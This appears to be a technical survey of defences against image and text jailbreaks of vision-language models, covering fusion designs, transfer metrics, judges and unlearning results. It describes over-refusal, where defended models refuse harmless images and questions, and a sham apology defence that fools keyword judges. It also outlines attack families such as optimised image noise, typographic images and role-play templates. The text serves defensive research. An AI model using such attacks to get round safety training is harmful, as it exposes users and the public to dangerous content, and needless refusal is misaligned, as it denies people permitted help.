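# Defending vision-language models against jailbreaks through images and text: joint methods and whether robustness transfers

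## How images and text reach the same language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to read scanned forms, explain charts and turn screenshots into code. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request that its safety training should have made it refuse. Attackers can jailbreak a VLM through images as well as text, and the two channels differ enough that a defence built for one may do little to protect the other. Researchers usually measure how well attacks work by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack inputs that get an answer a stated judge considers harmful. Cross-modal transfer is the drop in ASR in one channel that results from a defence trained or applied only in the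 other.

How much robustness to expect to transfer between images and text depends on where the model combines the two inputs and which parts of the model had learned to refuse before the inputs were connected.

### One request, from pixels to answer

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of an electricity bill and types "When is this due?" A tokeniser splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. The photograph first goes through a vision encoder, a separate neural network that divides the picture into square patches and computes a vector of features for each patch. The language model cannot use these vectors directly because they come from a different network, so a fusion mechanism converts them or feeds their content in by another path. The language model then processes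 both the text and the image.

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, write the whole journey in one line:

$$e_I = \mathcal{V}_\theta(x_I), \qquad e_{IT} = \mathcal{P}_\psi(e_I), \qquad y_T = \mathcal{L}_\sigma(e_T, e_{IT})$$

Here $x_I$ is the image, $\mathcal{V}$ the vision encoder, $\mathcal{P}$ the fusion mechanism, $\mathcal{L}$ the language model, $e_T$ the embedded question and $y_T$ the answer. The subscripts $\theta$, $\psi$ and $\sigma$ stand for three separate sets of weights. The distinction matters because many defences change only one set.

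The language model produces its answer one token at a time, each with a probability that depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer.

A refusal is a sequence of tokens that training has made likely after certain inputs. No separate component checks whether the request is acceptable unless the operator adds a filter.

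### Three fusion designs

The simplest fusion mechanism is a projector. Liu, Li and colleagues used one in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) for LLaVA, an open VLM that joins the image encoder CLIP to the language model Vicuna. A single trained matrix $W$ multiplies each feature vector, $H_v = W Z_v$, to produce a vector the same length as a word embedding. LLaVA-1.5 (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder turns each image into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 feature vectors, and the model concatenates them with the embeddings of the typed instruction (*Imp*, 2024). The electricity bill therefore takes up 576 positions in the sequence, and the question perhaps half a dozen. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the later Qwen2.5-VL models also put their patch vectors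 into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token.

A Q-Former (querying transformer) compresses image features before they reach the language model. *BLIP-2* (2023) placed this small network between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model, meaning that training left the weights of both unchanged. The Q-Former has a fixed set of learned query vectors, 32 in BLIP-2, which collect information from the image features through cross-attention, an operation in which one set of vectors draws a weighted mixture from another. The language model receives only the 32 resulting vectors, however detailed the image is. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) also feeds the typed instruction into the Q-Former, where it interacts with the queries. This matters for defenders because changing the wording of the instruction can also change the image information that reaches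 the language model.

With gated cross-attention, the image never takes a place in the text sequence at all. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, inserted new layers between the frozen layers of a language model. In each new layer, every text position draws a mixture of visual information out of the image features and adds it to its own representation $h$. Leaving out the feed-forward part of the layer, which has the same kind of gate, the step is

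$$h \leftarrow h + \tanh(\alpha)\cdot \mathrm{CrossAttn}(h, Z)$$

where $Z$ holds the image features and $\alpha$ is a learned number that starts at zero. Since $\tanh(0)=0$, the model begins its visual training as exactly the language model it was before, and image information comes in only as $\alpha$ moves. IDEFICS, an open model family that *OBELICS* (2023) introduced in sizes of 9 and 80 billion parameters, follows this design closely, with LLaMA as the frozen language model. In practice, *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports, developers insert one such block after every four layers of the language model, which adds new weights amounting to about a quarter of its size.

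Defence results on the first IDEFICS concern a design, gated cross-attention, that its developers have since dropped. In *What matters when building vision-language models?*, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) compared it with plain concatenation on four benchmarks of ordinary visual tasks. With the encoder and language model frozen, cross-attention averaged 66.7 and concatenation 60.3. When they let training adjust those two parts through small added matrices, cross-attention averaged 67.3 and concatenation 69.5, and they built Idefics2 on concatenation.

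The three categories still hold, though the boundaries between them are less clear. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts existing models into much the same groups, placing Qwen-VL among the query-based models and its successor Qwen2-VL among the projection-based ones. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a hybrid from the same family, with a projector that merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token and a mechanism that injects visual tokens from several encoder layers into corresponding layers of the language model. Unlearning experiments, discussed later, give some evidence that the fusion mechanism affects how well a defence transfers, so a defence that worked on LLaVA may not work as well on a model built like Qwen3-VL.

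### Where safety training acts

Developers teach refusal mostly by training the language model, whose weights are $\sigma$, on text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of requests and desired responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model to score responses the way people would, then adjusts the language model towards high scores. Visual training usually comes afterwards and uses data meant for purposes other than teaching refusal.

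Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model, Vicuna, and trained only the matrix $W$ on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then updated both $W$ and Vicuna on 158,000 samples: 58,000 conversations about pictures, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions. None of the three kinds of sample was designed to teach refusal. The second stage changed the weights that held any refusals Vicuna had learned from text, while training the model to answer every question about every image.

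Freezing the language model avoids that harm. InstructBLIP does this, as does *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which trains only a projector for text-only language models. The model then behaves exactly as before on text-only inputs, including in what it refuses. But an image gives it vectors of a kind that its safety training never included, and freezing doesn't guarantee how it will respond to them.

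### Pixels, tokens and the attacks they allow

An image is close to continuous. A colour picture of 336 by 336 pixels consists of about 339,000 numbers, and an attacker can change each of them by an amount too small to notice. Every step from pixel to answer is differentiable, so anyone who has the model's weights can compute how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the probability of a given answer, then use that gradient to adjust the pixels and make the answer more likely. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives the usual constraint that the perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small limit. The norm determines what counts as small. With $p=\infty$, many pixels may each change a little, while $p=0$ limits how many may change.

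An attacker cannot adjust text gradually, as they can an image, because each position holds one token from a finite vocabulary. Swapping even a single token can visibly change the meaning. Gradients with respect to the embeddings can still guide a search, but the search has to end at real tokens.

Typed text can add only vocabulary embeddings to the language model's input sequence, while an image can add any vector that the encoder and fusion mechanism can produce, and most of those vectors match no word. Dai and colleagues describe the image features in InstructBLIP as a "soft prompt", the established term for instructions made of free vectors instead of words.

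Defence papers test against attacks from a handful of families. Two surveys, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), cover most of these families under varying names.

- Optimised image noise is a faint perturbation, computed from gradients, that pushes the model towards a harmful answer.
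- Typographic images carry the request as written text inside the picture, while the typed text looks harmless.
- Images related to the query show the object or activity in question, and the typed text refers to the picture without naming it.
- Text templates and role-play wrap a harmful request in a fictional scene, a persona or an innocent-looking task.
- Optimised text suffixes are strings that an automated search has found and that weaken refusal when they follow a request.

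How an attacker can use these depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can therefore compute gradients, as anyone can with an openly released model. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, so they must either search by trial and error or prepare the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target. (The second method is called a transfer attack, which is unrelated to cross-modal transfer of a defence.) Grey-box access lies in between. It is common with VLMs because many reuse a public vision encoder, so an attacker may have the encoder's weights $\theta$ even when the language model is secret. Li and colleagues note that adversarial images aimed at the encoder alone can be enough for an attack.

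Of 65 peer-reviewed works that Jain and colleagues characterise in detail, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mixture. Images or video feature in 58 of them. Attackers have focused on image inputs far more than the share of safety training devoted to those inputs would suggest. The attacker's level of access also limits the defender's options, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without its external filters.

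### Adversarial training as a game

Adversarial training means training on inputs altered to make the model fail, so that it learns to withstand them. Li and colleagues trace it to work on image classifiers by Madry and colleagues in 2018. For a VLM with weights $\phi = (\theta,\psi,\sigma)$, a general form of the objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x_I,x_T,y)}\left[\ \max_{\delta_I \in S_I,\ \delta_T \in S_T}\ \ell\big(\mathcal{F}_\phi(x_I+\delta_I,\ x_T+\delta_T),\ y\big)\right]$$

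The target $y$ is the response the developer wants, which is a refusal for a harmful request and an ordinary answer for a harmless one. The loss $\ell$ grows as that response becomes less likely. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted alterations of image and text that together increase the loss most. The outer minimisation represents the defender, who adjusts the model's weights to keep the loss low even in this worst case. Training alternates between the two steps. The plus sign means ordinary addition for images, but for text it stands for swapping or appending tokens, or shifting their embeddings.

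Defending only one channel is equivalent to setting the alteration in the other to zero. If $\delta_T = 0$ throughout training, the model is trained only against altered images, and any robustness to altered text is cross-modal transfer.

The formula does not guarantee real protection, for two reasons. The inner maximum is far too hard to compute exactly, so training uses the worst attack that a limited search finds, and a stronger search may later find a worse one. The choice of permitted sets matters even more. If $S_I$ contains only faint noise, the objective does not cover typographic images, because a page of writing is not a slightly altered version of a harmless photograph. Robustness to noise may still help against typographic images, but this does not follow from the formula.

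### Two opposed expectations

Chakraborty and colleagues argued in 2024 that all inputs, whatever their mix, are "ultimately fused into the language space" and so must pass through the language model. A language model that has learned not to continue towards harmful content should therefore hold back however the request arrived. If the argument holds, developers can do their safety work in text and protect the image channel with little extra work, perhaps audio and video as well. This would help because text data are plentiful, while unsafe pairs of image and text are laborious to collect, and no collection could cover all the combinations an attacker might try.

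The same diagram also supports the opposing case, that safety training on text may not protect against harmful images. This training teaches a language model to refuse inputs that fall in the region of its internal space where harmful sentences fall, but a harmful image may fall elsewhere. LLaVA's training objective doesn't prevent this, because it only rewards $W$ for producing vectors that lead to correct captions and answers, and vectors outside the space that sentences occupy can do that too. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that most unsafe inputs with images do fall outside the refusal region, although the refusal mechanism learned from text still works when they are moved into it. If that is right, the hopeful case is correct that this mechanism can work on inputs with images, but wrong that harmful images will usually trigger it.

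*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) explains why it matters whether unlearning carries over from text to images. Unlearning is a form of further training that lowers the probability of chosen harmful answers. If its effect carries over, the attack surface shrinks considerably; otherwise, developers get a false sense of safety from a model that has passed its text tests.

The image and text channels share only the language model, so a defence that changes only the vision encoder cannot affect answers to requests without an image. Text training can change $\sigma$, which both channels use, so its effects could in principle transfer to images. This transfer may vary between attacks. Text training probably has the best chance of helping when the model transcribes a typographic image, because transcription turns the request back into tokens. Optimised noise, however, need not correspond to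 any words.

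## Measuring whether protection carries from one channel to the other

A low attack success rate on images after text training does not by itself show that protection transferred. The model may have resisted those images from the start, the judge may have overlooked harmful answers, or the model may now refuse almost everything. To rule these out, evaluators have to attack both channels before and after the defence, and also send harmless requests through each.

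### The two-by-two test

The test fits in a table, with the channel that developers defended in the rows and the channel that evaluators attack in the columns.

| | Attack through text | Attack through images |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence in text** | Did the defence work? | Did it transfer to images? |
| **Defence in images** | Did it transfer to text? | Did the defence work? |

Each cell holds two ASRs, one measured before the defence and one after. The "before" ASRs come from the same undefended model, so they are identical in both rows if the rows use the same test requests. In that case, a full test of one model with one judge takes six ASRs, two before the defence and four after. Not every study fills in both rows. *One Modality to Forget Them All* points out that Chakraborty and colleagues tested only the top row in 2024.

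Write $b_c$ for the ASR through channel $c$ before the defence, and $a_{d,c}$ for the ASR through the same channel after a defence in channel $d$. The relative ASR reduction is

$$R_{d,c} = \frac{b_c - a_{d,c}}{b_c}$$

For a defence in text ($T$), transfer to images ($I$) can then take the form of a ratio or a difference:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{R_{T,I}}{R_{T,T}}, \qquad \text{transfer gap} = R_{T,T} - R_{T,I}$$

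Suppose text training lowers the text ASR from 40% to 4% and the image ASR from 80% to 40%. The relative reductions are 0.9 and 0.5, which gives a transfer ratio of 0.56 and a transfer gap of 0.4. Comparing absolute reductions would misleadingly suggest that image attacks were reduced more, since the image ASR fell by 40 points and the text ASR by only 36. But text attacks now succeed a tenth as often as before, and image attacks half as often.

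Relative reductions can also mislead, so readers need the raw ASRs as well. The transfer ratio is 1 whether both reductions are 90% or both are 5%. A reduction also means little when the starting ASR is very low. *One Modality to Forget Them All* reports that, according to one of its judges, IDEFICS had an ASR of 0.3% on a set of 500 typographic images before any unlearning. Even a fall to zero from there would be almost no evidence that the defence works.

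They also need to know whether a paper's "gap" is the difference between the ASRs left after a defense or between the relative reductions in ASR. The same study gives LLaVA-1.5 a gap of 40 percentage points after unlearning through images, which matches the difference between the remaining ASRs, 40.3% through text and 0.3% through images. The relative reductions from the same measurements differ by 54 points.

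### The same harmful content in both channels

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate, just as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival among patients in general. They define the quantity being estimated by a criterion for harmful answers, a distribution of harmful requests and the conditions of the attack. Two ASRs support a conclusion about safety only if the quantities they estimate are comparable and each ASR measures its quantity validly. Their example of a meaningless comparison is three-year survival under the standard treatment against two-year survival under a new one, a mismatch that a larger trial would not fix.

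In a transfer test, only the channel should vary. If the typed requests concern fraud and the images concern weapons, a difference in ASR may come from the topic, since a model may have learned to refuse one topic more firmly than the other. Differences in attack style also distort the comparison, as when evaluators compare a blunt typed question with an image that comes with an elaborate role-play. The number of attempts should match too, because the ASR for one try per request isn't comparable to the ASR for the best of several tries.

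*One Modality to Forget Them All* found no existing test of transfer from images to text, so it built one. The researchers identified 12 harmful concepts in the images they had used for unlearning and wrote six typed requests about each, ranging from direct questions to fictional scenes. These requests match the images by concept, though not one to one. With only 72 requests, an ASR of 40% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and more if the six versions of a concept tend to succeed or fail together. To test transfer from text to images, the researchers took typed requests from one public dataset and typographic images from another. The results for the two directions therefore come from different requests, which makes it harder to say in which direction protection transfers better.

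### A baseline from paired requests

Pairing each typed request with an image version of the same request gives a cleaner comparison. MM-SafetyBench, a public benchmark, contains such pairs. Zhang and colleagues took 972 unsafe pairs from eight categories of harm and recorded how often undefended models refused each version. Their measurements cover only the "before" part of the test, and higher refusal rates are safer. The last column below gives each model's drop in refusal rate from text to image as a share of its refusal rate on text.

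| Model | Refuses text version | Refuses image version | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 | 99% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 | 31% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (closed) | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 | 32% |

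Refusal rates fell by an average of 31.61 points across the four open models. LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision lost nearly the same number of points, but LLaVA-NeXT stopped refusing almost entirely, while Llama 3.2 Vision kept about two thirds of its refusal rate, as did the two closed models. The problem therefore persists in models after the early LLaVA ones, but in a milder form.

A model might stop refusing only because it didn't understand the combined request in the text and picture. Zhang and colleagues made two checks for this. In the first, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compared the two versions of each request and found the same intent in 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs, respectively. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the instructions included only the typed part of the image version, so the judges couldn't confirm that the picture supplied a missing harmful element.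 Where the typed part conveyed the whole intent by itself, the request had never really moved into the image channel.

The second check, on what the open models did with the requests, is more convincing. GPT-5.4-mini compared the answers that were not refusals with the original typed request and sorted them into those that addressed it, those that partly addressed it and those that were off-topic. The first two groups made up 83.05% of these answers from LLaVA-1.5, 93.75% from LLaVA-NeXT, 97.67% from Qwen2.5-VL and 95.24% from Llama 3.2 Vision, so the models usually did interpret the request correctly. It is less clear how far they fulfilled it. For LLaVA-NeXT, 25% of the answers fully addressed the request and 68.75% partly addressed it. An answer can also be on topic without being harmful, so these percentages are not ASRs.

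In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), text-only attacks were slightly more effective overall than attacks that included an image. Twenty-six experienced testers wrote 363 pairs of harmful requests, one version with an image and one without, using the same attack strategy within each pair. Van Doren and Ford sent the requests to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, all models from before 2025. Seventeen annotators then rated the harm in each answer on a five-point scale without knowing which model had written it or whether the request had included an image. For Qwen VL Plus, the versions with images were more effective.

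The mix of image versions may explain part of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues. In 211 of the 363, the testers paired harmful text with a harmless image, so the request still arrived as typed text. In 89 they embedded text in the image, and in the other 63 they paired a harmful image with harmless text. An average over all 363 therefore mostly measures what happens when someone adds an image to a typed request. Evaluators who want to know about requests in the image itself need a separate ASR for each category of attack.

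### How the judge changes the result

The simplest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to search the answer for refusal phrases. *One Modality to Forget Them All* searches for 28 strings and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. The list includes "I cannot" and "I apologize", but also single words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", so the search can count a harmful answer with a warning attached as a refusal. After unlearning, LLaVA-1.5 sometimes repeated the question over and over or kept replying that it did not know, and the search counted these useless answers as successful attacks.

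The study's second judge was Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta that labels content as safe or unsafe and can take the image into account. The two judges can give very different results. Before unlearning, IDEFICS had an ASR of 0.3% on typographic images according to Llama Guard, but 92.6% on the same images by string matching.

To find out how far to trust either judge, the researchers asked three people to label answers without seeing the model's name, the stage of the experiment or the automated scores. All three labelled a shared set of 175 answers. Their agreement on whether an answer was safe or unsafe reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used the majority label as the standard for the automated judges.

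People considered 69% of the answers that string matching flagged as harmful to be unsafe (its precision), and string matching flagged 72% of all the answers people considered unsafe (its recall). Llama Guard had a precision of 90% but a recall of only 51%. Among answers given after unlearning, it missed 74% of the unsafe ones, many of which complied only partly or in subtle ways.

This change in the miss rate matters more for a transfer test than the misses themselves. A judge that always caught half of the unsafe answers would halve both ASRs and leave $R$ unchanged. But suppose human labels showed the ASR falling from 60% to 20%, a relative reduction of 67%. Ignoring false alarms, a judge that caught 51% of the unsafe answers before the defence and 26% afterwards would show a fall from about 31% to 5%, overstating the reduction as 83%. String matching can understate the reduction, because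 broken text after unlearning inflates the remaining ASR. If a judge's errors also differ between typed requests and images, they distort the transfer gap directly, so the comparison with human labels should cover each channel separately.

Refusal rates raise a similar difficulty, because an answer that is not a refusal may still be harmless. Zhang and colleagues tested undefended LLaVA-1.5 on unsafe requests from VLGuard, a dataset of images with instructions. The model refused 8.42% of them, as judged by GPT-4o mini, but a version of Llama Guard for images rated 94.80% of its answers harmless. Counting every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack would give an ASR of about 92%, while counting only the answers that Llama Guard did not rate harmless would give about 5%.

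An undefended model's refusal rate can differ between experiments, even on the same benchmark. In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 refused 0.62% of the image requests from MM-SafetyBench (6 of 972). In their later comparison of defences, the undefended model refused 25.39% of a test set from the same benchmark (196 of 772). Qwen2.5-VL's rate fell from 49.79% to 36.53%, so a judge that simply counted more responses as refusals cannot explain both changes. Comparing a "before" figure from one experiment with an "after" figure from the other would mix the effect of the defence with the effect of the changed set-up, so both figures have to come from the same requests, settings and judge.

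### Why ASR needs over-refusal and utility beside it

A model that refused everything would be useless, but it would get a perfect score on the two-by-two test. Its relative reduction would be 1 in both channels, its transfer ratio 1 and its transfer gap 0.

Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, suspected that something like this explained the best defence results of the time. Simple attacks often succeeded against VLMs, yet simple defences seemed to stop them almost completely. The paper compiles earlier results on FigStep, a benchmark of typographic images. Fine-tuning on safety examples cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR from 90.40% to 0.00%, and AdaShield, which only adds protective instructions to the prompt, cut MiniGPT-v2's from 95.71% to 0.00%.

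Guo and colleagues then gave defended models safe images with a plain request for a description, and text questions with the harmful content removed. The models refused both kinds of harmless input at high rates. Some of the text questions no longer made sense without their images, which could explain some of those refusals, but not the refusals to describe safe images. The near-zero ASRs had come partly from a general tendency to refuse, which tests on harmful inputs alone could not reveal.

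The choice of judge also affected the results. When Guo and colleagues compared keyword matching with Llama Guard, the two mostly agreed no more often than chance. They also tested a sham defence that told the model to answer and then add an apology. On FigStep, it brought the ASR of three models close to zero. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of harmless visual tasks, it raised InternVL2's measured refusal rate from 0% to 100% but reduced its accuracy only slightly. The model was evidently still answering, but keyword matching counted each apology as a refusal. Keyword matching can therefore overstate both safety and over-refusal.

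These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but over-refusal remains a problem in newer work. In their 2026 comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that a 2025 fine-tuning recipe made four open models refuse between 98% and 100% of the unsafe image requests on two benchmarks, but also many harmless ones. Judged only on refusals of unsafe requests, the recipe would have looked as good as Zhang and colleagues' own method, which reduced utility far less.

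Over-refusal and utility need separate measurements. A defended model may still attempt every harmless task but perform worse, or it may perform most tasks as well as before but refuse harmless requests that mention, for example, a knife. Van Doren and Ford recommend a similar separation for harmful requests, measuring both how often the model engages and how harmful its answers are when it does. Of their four models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the lowest ASR, at about 11%, and a high rate of outright refusals. Both figures are needed to show how it achieved that result.

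Both kinds of harm to ordinary use can appear in the untrained channel. *One Modality to Forget Them All* checks utility with text questions after unlearning through text, and with questions about images after unlearning through images, so neither check would reveal damage in the other channel. The three models also answered only 3.0% to 10.5% of the text benchmark's questions correctly before unlearning, which left their scores little room to fall.

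### What a transfer claim must report

- The raw ASRs before and after the defence in both channels, with the number of requests and of attempts at each, beside the relative reductions, transfer ratio and transfer gap.
- How the requests in the two channels correspond, with separate results for each category of attack.
- The judge, its instructions, and its precision and recall against human labels, checked in each channel and on answers from before and after the defence.
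- Over-refusal and utility in both channels, including harmless images that contain text.
- Whether the attacks were adaptive, meaning that whoever designed them knew the defence.

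## Unlearning harmful answers through one channel

Unlearning is well suited to testing whether robustness transfers because researchers can train the same weights with the same loss and change only whether the harmful examples come as text or images. In such tests, unlearning from text has mostly protected against attacks through images too. Unlearning from images has protected against harmful typed requests well in some models but only partly in others.

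### A loss with three terms

Chakraborty and colleagues and *One Modality to Forget Them All* use the same loss, which other researchers had already applied to text-only language models:

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell(x_h, y_h) + \ell(x_h, y_r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0 \,\|\, p_\phi;\ x_n\big)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful request, $y_h$ a harmful answer to it, $y_r$ a refusal and $x_n$ a harmless request. The loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. $p_0$ and $p_\phi$ are the predictions of the original model and the model being trained.

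The harm term has a minus sign, so training that lowers $\mathcal{L}$ raises the loss on the harmful answer and makes that answer less likely. Researchers call this gradient ascent. The term has no lower bound, because each tenfold fall in a token's probability raises its loss by about 2.3 and lowers $\mathcal{L}$ by 1.15, whether the fall is from 10% to 1% or from one in a million to one in ten million. Training on this term alone would therefore keep making the harmful answer less likely long after it had become practically impossible. Harmful answers consist mostly of ordinary words, so the model would probably lose some of its general ability to write.

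The refusal term raises the probability of a fixed refusal to the same request. Without this term, training would make the harmful answer unlikely but wouldn't specify a replacement, so the model could produce gibberish instead.

The KL divergence compares the trained model's next-token predictions on harmless requests with those of a frozen copy of the original. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the trained model gives less probability to tokens the original favoured. It helps preserve the original behaviour only on the kinds of request that appear among the harmless examples. For text training, both studies use TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, so the loss does little to prevent refusals of harmless questions about, say, kitchen knives.

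Unlike unlearning, ordinary safety fine-tuning on refusals has no harm term. Chakraborty and colleagues suspect that this makes it easier to defeat, because a fine-tuned model tends to continue once a jailbreak has drawn out a few harmful words, while an unlearned model has been trained to avoid harmful text. They give examples in which an unlearned LLaVA starts to describe the objects in a picture and then refuses to continue, but they don't measure how often this happens.

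In their main experiments, both studies train only the language model, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds a trainable correction, giving $W + sBA$, where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices and $s$ is a fixed scale. Training runs for 1,000 steps, with two examples per step.

### The case for text alone

Chakraborty and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. They took their harmful text from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of requests and answers. For comparison, they also trained the models on image attacks from either FigStep, which uses a single typographic format, or JailbreakV, which draws on eight attack sources.

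They then tested each model on typed requests and on two image-text sets: Jailbreak in Pieces, which combines optimised images with harmless-looking text, and a held-out part of JailbreakV. These are the ASRs for LLaVA-1.5 according to Llama Guard:

| Training | Typed requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailbreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.22% | 75.69% | 37.50% |
| Unlearning on text | 6.00% | 7.52% | 1.79% |
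| Unlearning on FigStep | 11.11% | 28.47% | 21.03% |
| Fine-tuning on FigStep | 15.11% | 61.11% | 38.22% |
| Fine-tuning on JailbreakV | 9.78% | 7.86% | 6.79% |

Text unlearning protected the image channel about as well on LLaVA-NeXT. It cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 54.86% to 2.08% on Jailbreak in Pieces and from 40.72% to 1.57% on JailbreakV. These results were the first strong evidence that developers might secure a VLM's image channel without collecting harmful images.

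The transfer ratios for LLaVA-1.5 look inflated, however. Measured with Llama Guard, the relative reduction is 63% on typed requests but 90% and 95% on the image-text sets, which gives ratios of 1.43 and 1.51. The typed test probably left little room for improvement, since Llama Guard rated only 16% of the undefended model's answers harmful. Otherwise, the ratios would mean that text training protected better against image-text attacks than against typed requests. Measured by matching refusal strings, the reductions are 93% on typed requests and 91% and 92% on the image-text sets, which is still nearly full transfer.

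Unlearning appeared to do little harm to ordinary use on images. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQA-v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures, went from 68.17% to 68.54%. On the held-out TruthfulQA questions, however, the average score from a model trained to predict human preferences fell from 0.49 to 0.31. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test whether the models refused harmless requests, so part of the protection may come from a general readiness to refuse.

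### Did the images cover enough?

Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that multimodal unlearning brought no added benefit over unlearning with text alone and took about six times as long (14.7 hours against 2.2 on the same type of graphics card). Their table supports the finding of no added benefit only for images from FigStep, the only ones they used for unlearning. Their fine-tuning results show that the choice of images could matter a lot. With the same method, the ASR on Jailbreak in Pieces was 61.11% after training on FigStep and 7.86% after training on JailbreakV. They did not try unlearning on JailbreakV, which would have been a fairer comparison with text. They attribute the weak multimodal result to poor coverage of the possible attacks.

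In a later study, *Words Before Pixels*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled the content better by presenting the same examples in different forms. They took examples from VLGuard and wrote a text version of each, replacing the picture with a description. They used negative preference optimisation, which is similar to gradient ascent but makes smaller updates as the harmful answer becomes unlikely. They measured success as the share of unsafe test requests that the model refused or answered irrelevantly, so broken output also counted as safe.

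Undefended LLaVA-1.5 scored 28.7%. Unlearning on 1,000 image-text examples raised this to 35.3%, and unlearning on 1,000 text examples raised it to 58.8%. A mixture of 500 of each reached 46.6%, less than text alone at the same total size. The best result, 97.5%, came from 500 image-text and 1,000 text examples, but that set was 50% larger than the others, so mixing the channels may not have caused the gain. Training on it also raised the rate of refused or irrelevant answers to safe requests to 35.1%, from 10.6% in the undefended model.

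Yao and colleagues obtained a more convincing result by choosing which pictures to replace. Their method, ModRoute, calculates how strongly the loss on each example depends on the pixels, then replaces the picture with a description in the examples where the dependence is greatest. LLaVA-1.5 refused or missed 97.6% of unsafe requests when half the examples were converted this way, but only 46.3% when all of them were. On the paper's combined measure of safety and utility, ModRoute scored 0.847, compared with 0.581 for converting a random half.

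On the newer InternVL3-8B, unlearning on the original image-text pairs made the model refuse or fail to address nearly all safe requests as well. These results support using text as the main source of examples, but they contradict the claim that images add nothing.

### Both directions on three models

*One Modality to Forget Them All* repeated text unlearning and also tested the reverse, unlearning through images. It used three models whose language models all belong to the LLaMA family but receive images differently: LLaVA-1.5-7B through a projector, InstructBLIP-7B through a Q-Former and IDEFICS-9B through gated cross-attention. For the text direction, the researchers trained on 1,500 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on 750 typed requests and 500 FigStep images. For the image direction, they trained on 1,500 image-text attacks from JailbreakV, with VQA-v2 as the harmless data,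 and tested on 1,000 more such attacks and the 72 typed requests they had written themselves.

Text unlearning transferred almost fully in all three models. The attack success rate on FigStep, judged by refusal strings, fell from 85.6% to 0.9% for LLaVA, from 96.6% to 4.4% for InstructBLIP and from 92.6% to 0.0% for IDEFICS. On typed requests, between 2.0% and 7.4% of attacks still succeeded. The transfer ratios were between 1.02 and 1.05.

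The results of unlearning through images vary much more:

| Model and judge | Image-text attacks | Typed requests | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, refusal strings | 64.1% → 0.3% | 73.6% → 40.3% | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Llama Guard | 51.1% → 2.4% | 36.1% → 13.9% | 0.65 |
| InstructBLIP, refusal strings | 90.1% → 0.7% | 95.2% → 3.1% | 0.98 |
| InstructBLIP, Llama Guard | 26.9% → 1.2% | 15.3% → 2.8% | 0.86 |
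| IDEFICS, refusal strings | 76.5% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 31.9% | 0.68 |
| IDEFICS, Llama Guard | 28.5% → 7.9% | 31.9% → 9.7% | 0.96 |

When ASR is measured by matching refusal strings, LLaVA's relative reduction is 99.5% on image-text attacks but only 45.2% on typed requests, a ratio of 0.45. With Llama Guard, the reductions are 95.3% and 61.5%, a ratio of 0.65. Since string matching tends to overstate the ASR after unlearning and Llama Guard tends to understate it, the true ASR on typed requests is probably between 13.9% and 40.3%. Anywhere in that range, a typed request still has a fair chance of getting a harmful answer from LLaVA when an image-text attack no longer does.

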